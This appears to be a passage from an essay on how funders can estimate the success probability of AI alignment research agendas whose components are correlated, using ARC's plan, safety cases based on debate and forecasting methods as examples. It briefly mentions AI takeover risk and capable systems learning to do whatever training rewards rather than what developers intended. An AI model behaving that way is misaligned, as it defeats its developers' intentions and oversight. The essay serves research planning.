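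Multiplying the probabilities of the two bets can count the same risk twice. People can't find explanations that don't exist, so the second bet can succeed only if the first does, and the chance that both succeed equals the chance that the second does. If "less than 50-50" means 45%, both bets succeed with probability 45%. Multiplying that by 90% for the first bet would be correct only if the 45% already assumed that explanations exist. With a 45% chance that both bets succeed, the overall 10% implies about a 22% chance that ARC reaches its goals in time if both bets are right. Christiano doesn't give the 22% figure, but readers can judge whether it seems reasonable.

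Christiano has also said that recent changes to the plan move the difficulty to its earlier steps and make the later ones look more plausible. Such a change can make the agenda a better use of money even if the joint probability stays the same. Suppose the conditional probabilities of success for three stages change from 60%, 40% and 40% to 15%, 80% and 80%. The joint probability is 9.6% in both cases. If each stage takes two years and work stops at the first failure, the expected length of the work falls from 3.7 years to 2.5. Christiano thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

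The joint probability is only one part of his case for the work. He estimates that ARC's next few years of work would reduce the risk of a takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. The estimate accounts for smaller benefits and for progress that might happen without ARC. It also reflects his view that the work would matter most as a backup if existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he gives a 20–30% chance.

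Christiano worries that the existing methods would fail together. Many researchers try to shape what networks learn in training, and he calls these bets "very correlated with one another". If capable systems always learn to do whatever training rewards, instead of what developers intended, none of these methods will work. Backing more of them would then add no protection, as with the ten safety techniques that Dung and Mai imagined.

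### Parts that can replace one another

Some plans fall between those that need every part to succeed and those that need only one. A model loosely inspired by a conversation with Nate Soares describes three "pillars" for avoiding the deployment of an unaligned AI: technical research, careful decisions by developers about what to deploy, and coordination among developers. Humanity needs 100 points across the three pillars. It could get about a third from each, or 90 from one and five from each of the others, but it generally needs at least a few from all three. In the model, the pillars are correlated because a more competent and better-informed world would do better on all of them. Success in one can also make another easier. For example, if researchers found a reliable way to read an AI system's intentions, developers could easily tell which systems not to deploy.

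Suppose each of the three pillars has a 60% chance of success. It earns 50 points if it succeeds and 20 if it doesn't. Any two successes are enough, because the total is then 120, while a single success gives only 90.

| Condition for avoiding catastrophe | Pillars independent | Pillars succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| All three must go well | 21.6% | 60% |
| Any two are enough | 64.8% | 60% |

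Multiplying the three probabilities, as though every pillar had to go well, gives 21.6%. If any two are enough, the right answer is about three times as high, and correlation slightly lowers it. One reader of the model preferred two pillars, reducing the burden of safety measures and getting developers to accept that burden. The model's author expected that it might break down under scrutiny because the pillars are so interconnected.

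A safety case is closer to a pure conjunction. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular way. Buhl and colleagues' *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) rests on four claims. If an argument needs four claims and each has an 85% chance of being true given the ones before it, the argument has a 52% chance of holding. In a safety case that relies on debate between AI systems, the judge is an obvious candidate for a shared cause of failure. In a simple model of debate, the truthful side wins if the judge rules correctly on the final disputed point, but a single wrong ruling there can let a false claim win. Claims that depend on the judge's rulings would then fail together.

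*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that research on alignment safety cases has departed from practice in the industries that invented them. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have tended to write justifications after development. The timing also affects scoring, because a team that updates its safety case during development can revise the probability of each claim as evidence arrives. If the team writes the case only at the end, a funder has nothing to update on until then.

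### What funders publish

Several funders of alignment research have described how they judge a cause or an application as a whole. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has long compared causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. In 2016 it said it was open to work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected benefit was high enough. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its recommenders how much value they see in giving each applicant more money, and uses software to turn their answers into allocations. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund have voted on applications using a numerical scale.

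None of the three appears to publish a probability for each component of an agenda, and neither do two British public programmes, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the Safeguarded AI programme of the research agency ARIA. Their staff may estimate components in private. The next example is therefore hypothetical, and shows what a funder would risk by multiplying component scores.

### A score that reverses a ranking

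Suppose a funder can afford only one of two agendas with equal costs and benefits. Agenda A has six components, each with a 70% chance of success. Agenda B has three independent components, each with a 55% chance. Multiplying the probabilities gives 11.8% for A and 16.6% for B, so the funder picks B.

Now suppose that A's components share a cause that is equally likely to give them all a 95% chance of success or all a 45% chance. Reviewers who judged the components one at a time would still give each 70%, but A's joint probability is 37%, more than twice B's. A overtakes B once the shared cause moves each component's chance of success about 12 percentage points either way, to 82% or 58%.

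A's proposer could also have raised the score by describing the work in less detail. The table shows the score if the proposer merges the six components into larger ones and reviewers judge each one's probability correctly but then multiply the probabilities as if the components were independent.

| Components that the proposer lists | Correct chance of each | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 70% | 11.8% |
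| Three, each combining two of the six | 55% | 16.9% |
| Two, each combining three | 47% | 22.5% |
| One | 37% | 37% |

The research is identical in every row. With three components, A looks almost the same as B and scores slightly higher. The score rises as components are merged because reviewers who judge a merged component correctly account for the dependence inside it, while multiplication ignores the dependence between the remaining components. When a proposer spells out every step, multiplication ignores dependence in more places.

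The funder would also be rewarding vagueness, because a merged component is harder to review. Reviewers can check whether each of six specific components is necessary and notice if one is missing. If the six are merged into one, reviewers may not notice a problem, and they may not correctly estimate the merged component's probability at 37%. Proposers who learned how the scores worked would have a reason to write shorter lists, whatever the state of their plans.

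As Matolcsi understood it, most researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks have no specific path to solving alignment in mind, and work on the basic science because it seems important. A funder can't multiply the probabilities of stages that nobody has written down, so such work would escape the penalty that multiplication puts on multi-part plans. Matolcsi thought ARC's full plan was hopeless, but argued that ARC deserved credit for having one, and that if it failed, people should judge the results by the standard they apply to researchers who never had a plan.

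## A procedure for estimating an agenda with correlated components

A funder who multiplies component scores doesn't account for how the components are connected. An estimator can do so by judging each component twice, once assuming that a shared cause is favourable and once assuming that it isn't. This also avoids the difficulty that led Yudkowsky to reject stage-by-stage estimates. The steps below apply the method to the invented agenda for detecting deception.

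Before starting the calculation, the estimator should write down a direct estimate of the probability that the whole agenda will succeed, say 10%. It is hard to make this estimate afterwards without being influenced by the calculation.

### Defining the payoff and sorting the components

The payoff needs a date and a test that two people would apply in the same way. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) needed the same precision in *Conditional Trees* to turn experts' loose ideas about AI risk into forecasting questions. "Power-seeking behaviour", for example, became a question about whether, by 2050, developers would have to try to disable an AI system that cost over $5 million after it did things such as hacking or manipulating people. For the invented agenda, the payoff might be that by the end of 2035 at least one developer of the largest AI models runs the check on every model before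 release, and an outside group has confirmed that the check detects deception in test cases.

The estimator then marks each component on the list as required, replaceable or optional. The calculation includes required components and leaves out optional ones. For a replaceable component, the estimator uses the chance that either it or a substitute works.

With this payoff, all five components are required, including cost, because a developer won't run a very expensive check on every model. If one audit a year were enough, cost would be replaceable. The 30% chance that developers would use an expensive check anyway raised the independence product by a fifth, but it raises the 29.6% from the example with explainable networks only to 30.7%. When the other four components succeed, cost usually does too, so developers seldom have to choose whether to use an expensive check.

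### Estimating under each state of the shared cause

Most agendas have several candidate shared causes. An estimator can rank them by how much each would change the components' chances, and keep the one or two strongest. The person proposing the plan may be part of a shared cause. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith gives the example of a chief executive who announces an overly specific plan for a company. The steps are correlated because the same person thought of the plan and has the power to push it through.

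If no single fact stands out as the shared cause, the cause can be that someone's general outlook is right. Carlsmith sketches an argument of this kind about AI risk, based only on whether artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2070 and whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about how likely it would then be to end in catastrophe.

For the invented agenda, the estimator chooses whether networks are explainable as the shared factor and keeps the earlier figures. There is a 50% chance that networks are explainable, and each component has a 90% chance of success if they are and a 30% chance if they are not. The chance that all five succeed is again 29.6%. The estimator should also average the two figures for each component, which gives 60%. If the estimator would have given a component 45% on its own, at least one of these figures needs to change.

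Some experimental evidence supports judging an outcome separately under two conditions. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions both directly and by giving probabilities conditional on a related event, which the experimenters then combined. The combined estimates were more accurate than the direct ones and more consistent when students answered again, apparently because combining reduced random errors and made the answers less extreme. But these students weren't estimating conjunctions, where errors that the components share don't cancel out.

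*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives an expression for the random error in a combined estimate, which depends on the characteristics of the separate judgements. Decomposition may reduce this error only a little. Suppose every judgement is typically off by ten percentage points, independently of the others. A direct estimate for the definition component is then off by ten. Averaging 90% and 30%, weighted by the chance of explainable networks, reduces the typical error only to about nine, because an error in that chance matters a lot when the two figures are far apart. With 70% and 50%, the typical error would be about seven.

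A second shared cause may not be worth adding. Suppose the price of computing is equally likely to be low or high. It shifts the probabilities of the scaling and cost components by eight percentage points either way if networks are explainable, and by 12 if they aren't. Including it raises the chance that all five components succeed from 29.6% to 29.9%, but the estimator must consider four states instead of two. A second cause matters more when it is about as strong as the first, or when it could block every component.

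### Factors outside the list

The estimator next allows for solutions that don't fit together and for components that nobody listed. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the five solutions work in one system, given that researchers find them all, and a 70% chance after that that nothing else prevents the payoff:

29.6% × 0.8 × 0.7 = 16.6%

Both factors are conditional on all five components succeeding, and networks are explainable in more than 99% of the futures where that happens. The estimator should therefore picture a world with explainable networks when judging both factors. The parts may well be easier to combine in that world, because researchers can see why a combination fails.

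### Checking the result against other estimates

The 16.6% differs from the direct estimate of 10%, so the estimator can look for changes that would reconcile them. Lowering the chance that networks are explainable from 50% to 30% gives almost exactly 10%, but it also lowers each component's marginal probability from 60% to 48%. Keeping the marginals at 60% and weakening the shared cause, so that components have an 80% chance in one state and 40% in the other, gives 9.5%. Whether either change is justified is a question about neural networks, which is easier to research than whether 10% or 16.6% feels right. If neither change seems justified, the direct estimate was probably too low.

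The estimator can also check the result by writing the opposite outcome as a conjunction, as Soares suggests. Suppose the estimator, starting afresh, gives a 70% chance that the project fails, an 80% chance that nobody else supplies a check given that failure, and a 90% chance that developers don't wait for one given both. These multiply to 50%. Adding the project's 16.6% chance of success leaves a third of the probability unaccounted for. About 20 points of this are cases where the project fails but developers get a check elsewhere or wait for one. The other 13 points are an inconsistency. The estimator has given the project a 70% chance of failure here but an 83.4% chance in the main calculation, and has to decide between them.

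The Fréchet bounds can reveal larger mistakes. Five components at 60% can't all succeed more than 60% of the time, so with the two extra factors the probability of the payoff can't exceed 33.6%. To keep a direct estimate of 40%, someone would have to raise the component probabilities or one of the factors, however strong they thought the shared cause was. If every shared cause pushes all the components the same way, the probability of the payoff can't fall below 4.4%.

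### Reporting a range

A single figure doesn't show how much the estimate depends on each guess, so in the table below the estimator changes one kind of input at a time, then all of them together.

| Input | Lower value | Payoff | Higher value | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that networks are explainable | 30% | 10% | 70% | 23% |
| Component chances in the two states | 80% and 40% | 9% | 95% and 25% | 22% |
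| Chance that nothing outside the list prevents the payoff | 45% | 13% | 72% | 21% |
| All three together | | 5% | | 39% |

The estimator might report about 17%, with a range from 5% to 39%. Carlsmith dislikes putting probabilities on his own probabilities, such as being 50% sure that his probability is above 80%. He suggests asking instead what figure he would reach after a given amount of further thought. The range can be read in a similar way, as the figures a careful person might reach after looking into the doubtful inputs.

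Uncertainty about an input doesn't always change the best estimate. Someone who can't decide between 30% and 70% for explainable networks should use the average, 50%, which leaves the payoff at 16.6%, halfway between the unrounded results for 30% and 70%. A funder comparing expected benefits can therefore use the central figure. The range is more useful for deciding what to investigate and for showing a funder how much another reviewer could reasonably disagree.

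### Updating on partial results

If researchers solve the definition component, the chance that all five succeed rises from 29.6% to 49% with the shared cause, and from 7.8% to 13% if the components are independent. Both estimates rise by a factor of 1/0.6 because the definition component had a 60% chance of success. With the shared cause, the estimator should also raise the chance of success for each remaining component to 75%, whereas under independence it is still 60%.

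A failure can be more informative than a success. If researchers learn that the definition is infeasible, the agenda fails whether or not its components are correlated. But if the components share a cause, this failure also lowers the chance that networks are explainable from 50% to 12.5%, and the chance that any other component succeeds from 60% to 37.5%. Suppose a funder also supports a different agenda whose three components depend on explainable networks in the same way. The chance that all three succeed falls from 38% to 11%. A funder who assumed independence would leave the estimate at 21.6%.

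How far to update depends on why the component failed. A proof that no exact definition can exist is strong evidence about the shared cause, but a leading researcher's departure is very weak evidence. The 37.5% applies only if the failure was the ordinary kind the estimator had in mind when writing 90% and 30%. Researchers who abandon a component would help others by saying what stopped them.

Knowing the shared cause can also save money. Suppose the whole agenda costs $10 million, and a $1 million study could settle whether networks are explainable. If they are, the agenda has a 33% chance of paying off, and if they aren't, about 0.1%. A funder who pays for the study and continues only after a good result spends $6 million on average and keeps nearly all of the 16.6% chance of success. In practice, a study would settle the question only partly, and a funder who stops at the first failed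 component already saves some money.

### Other tools

The procedure above averages over scenarios, which statisticians call a mixture. Its main competitors need different information.

| Tool | What the estimator supplies | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture over scenarios | The chance of each scenario, and of each component within it | The scenarios multiply, or components still depend on one another within a scenario |
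| Bayesian network | A diagram of what depends on what, and a probability for each combination of direct causes | Components have many direct causes |
| Copula | Each component's marginal probability, and a correlation for each pair | More than two yes-or-no components must all succeed |
| Reference class | Records of similar finished projects | Nobody has finished a similar project |
| Conditional tree | Events that would change the estimate, with a new estimate for each | Forecasters can't judge conditional probabilities consistently |

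A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each item depends directly only on the items whose arrows reach it. For the invented agenda, with explainable networks as the only cause, it needs the same 11 numbers as the mixture. If a second cause affects only scaling and cost, the network needs 16 numbers, while a mixture over four scenarios needs 23 because it needs a probability for every component in every scenario. A network can also include an arrow from the definition to the soundness test. But each extra arrow doubles the number of probabilities for the component it reaches, so a component with five yes-or-no causes needs 32. Leaving out an arrow is also a judgement that the two items have no direct connection.

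A copula is a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint distribution. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, describe it as an alternative to conditional distributions that requires only the separate distributions and the correlations between pairs. Those correlations may be easier to ask people for. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six methods in two experiments and found that asking people directly for a correlation was the most accurate.

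In one common version of the copula, each component has a hidden score drawn from a bell curve and succeeds if its score is high enough, and the scores are correlated. In the invented agenda, each pair of components succeeds together 45% of the time, a correlation of 0.375. With the hidden scores set to match, the copula gives about a 28% chance that all five succeed. This is close to 29.6%, but other models of the field with the same correlations gave 19% and 36.5%. An estimator who uses a bell curve is choosing among these answers without considering what the shared cause is. Clemen and Reilly note that the copula isn't fully unique for discrete quantities, and success or failure is the most extreme case. The copula is better suited to continuous quantities, such as the number of years each component will take.

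Reference class forecasting predicts how a project will turn out from the results of similar past projects. It can correct much of a planner's optimism, though not always enough. In 2004, planners expected a second tram line in Edinburgh to cost £320 million. Consultants who compared it with finished projects gave an 80% chance that it would cost no more than £400 million, and warned that even that figure was probably too low at such an early stage. The line opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices.

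A success rate taken from similar projects depends on which projects count as similar to the agenda. Past alignment agendas, university software projects and five-stage drug programmes would give very different success rates. A reference class may be more useful for estimating a single factor, such as how often separately built parts fail to work together.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees, a simplified Bayesian network that experts could learn in about ten minutes. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for an event, at least 10% likely by a certain date, that would greatly change this probability, and what the probability would be if the event happened. In most interviews, they repeated this for two later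 dates. They wrote 75 questions from the answers and had eight superforecasters judge how informative the questions were.

They measure an event's *value of information* by how far its outcome would be expected to move the forecast. For a final outcome U and an earlier event C:

VOI = P(C) × D(U given C) + P(not C) × D(U given not C)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the new forecast for U differs from the original one. Dividing by the largest possible value gives the share of the uncertainty about U that the answer would remove on average. In the invented agenda, learning whether networks are explainable would remove 43% of the uncertainty about whether all five components succeed. Learning whether the definition succeeds would remove 32%, or 15% if the components were independent. The measure therefore shows which result is most worth waiting for, leaving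 aside the cost of getting each one.

On average, McCaslin and colleagues found that their questions about events by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites, but their best question removed only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The question of whether an aligned AI system with general abilities would exist by 2070 removed 15% of the experts' uncertainty and 0.4% of the superforecasters'. Differences between the groups may be partly noise because there were so few participants.

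For a conjunctive agenda, the interviews would be most useful for finding shared causes, because a specialist in one component may name an event that also affects the other four. But the interviews are slow and expensive, and forecasters' first answers were often contradictory, implying that extinction together with some earlier event was more likely than extinction at all. For example, a forecaster might give extinction a 1% chance, the event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the event happens, but the last two estimates already imply at least a 2% chance of extinction. An estimator should check that each conditional probability, multiplied by the probability of its condition, does not exceed the unconditional probability.

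### Objections to the procedure

Leaving the correlation out of the estimate amounts to setting it to zero. Critics can object that nobody can calibrate a correlation for an agenda that people will attempt only once, but the same objection applies to a correlation of zero. This difficulty is also common outside alignment. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, observe that historical data on dependence are often unavailable or too expensive to collect, and conclude that expert judgement is then the only sensible option.

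Funders can test the estimators even if they can't test the agenda. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved people's accuracy by 6 to 11% in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments on world politics. But people who judge single quantities well don't necessarily judge dependence well, so a good record on ordinary questions is limited reassurance. A closer test would be to have estimators write down in advance how one component's result would change their figures for the others, then compare this with the figures they give once the result is known. McCaslin and colleagues suggest something similar for their own forecasters from 2030 onwards.

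The extra numbers also give a motivated estimator more room to inflate the result. A proponent could leave every component at 60% and raise the estimated chance of payoff from 4% to 28% just by making the shared cause stronger. Reviewers can limit this by publishing the independence product next to the final figure, which shows how much of the estimate comes from the shared cause. A funder can also set the chance of explainable networks once for every agenda that depends on them, so that a proponent who wants a higher figure has to raise it for competitors too. Neither measure stops proponents from exaggerating how much the cause matters to their own components, so someone with no stake in the agenda should supply those figures. Treating the components as independent also allows manipulation, since proponents can merge components until the product looks good.

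Stating a probability adds something to a well-written argument if readers would otherwise disagree about the probability it implies. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, which examined 41 intelligence reports, argues that a report hasn't made a meaningful forecast if readers infer widely different probabilities from it. "Promising but ambitious" could mean 5% to one funder and 40% to another. Written probabilities also let critics replace one figure and see what changes. The forum post *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends putting your own numbers into someone else's breakdown, since correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one.

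Numerical estimates add less when the argument already identifies the question that matters most. The agenda has about a one in three chance of success if networks are explainable and almost none if they aren't, so nearly all of the 16.6% comes from the first case. A funder who knows this and has a view on whether networks are explainable doesn't need the rest of the calculation, though the estimator might not have discovered how much depends on that question without doing the calculation.
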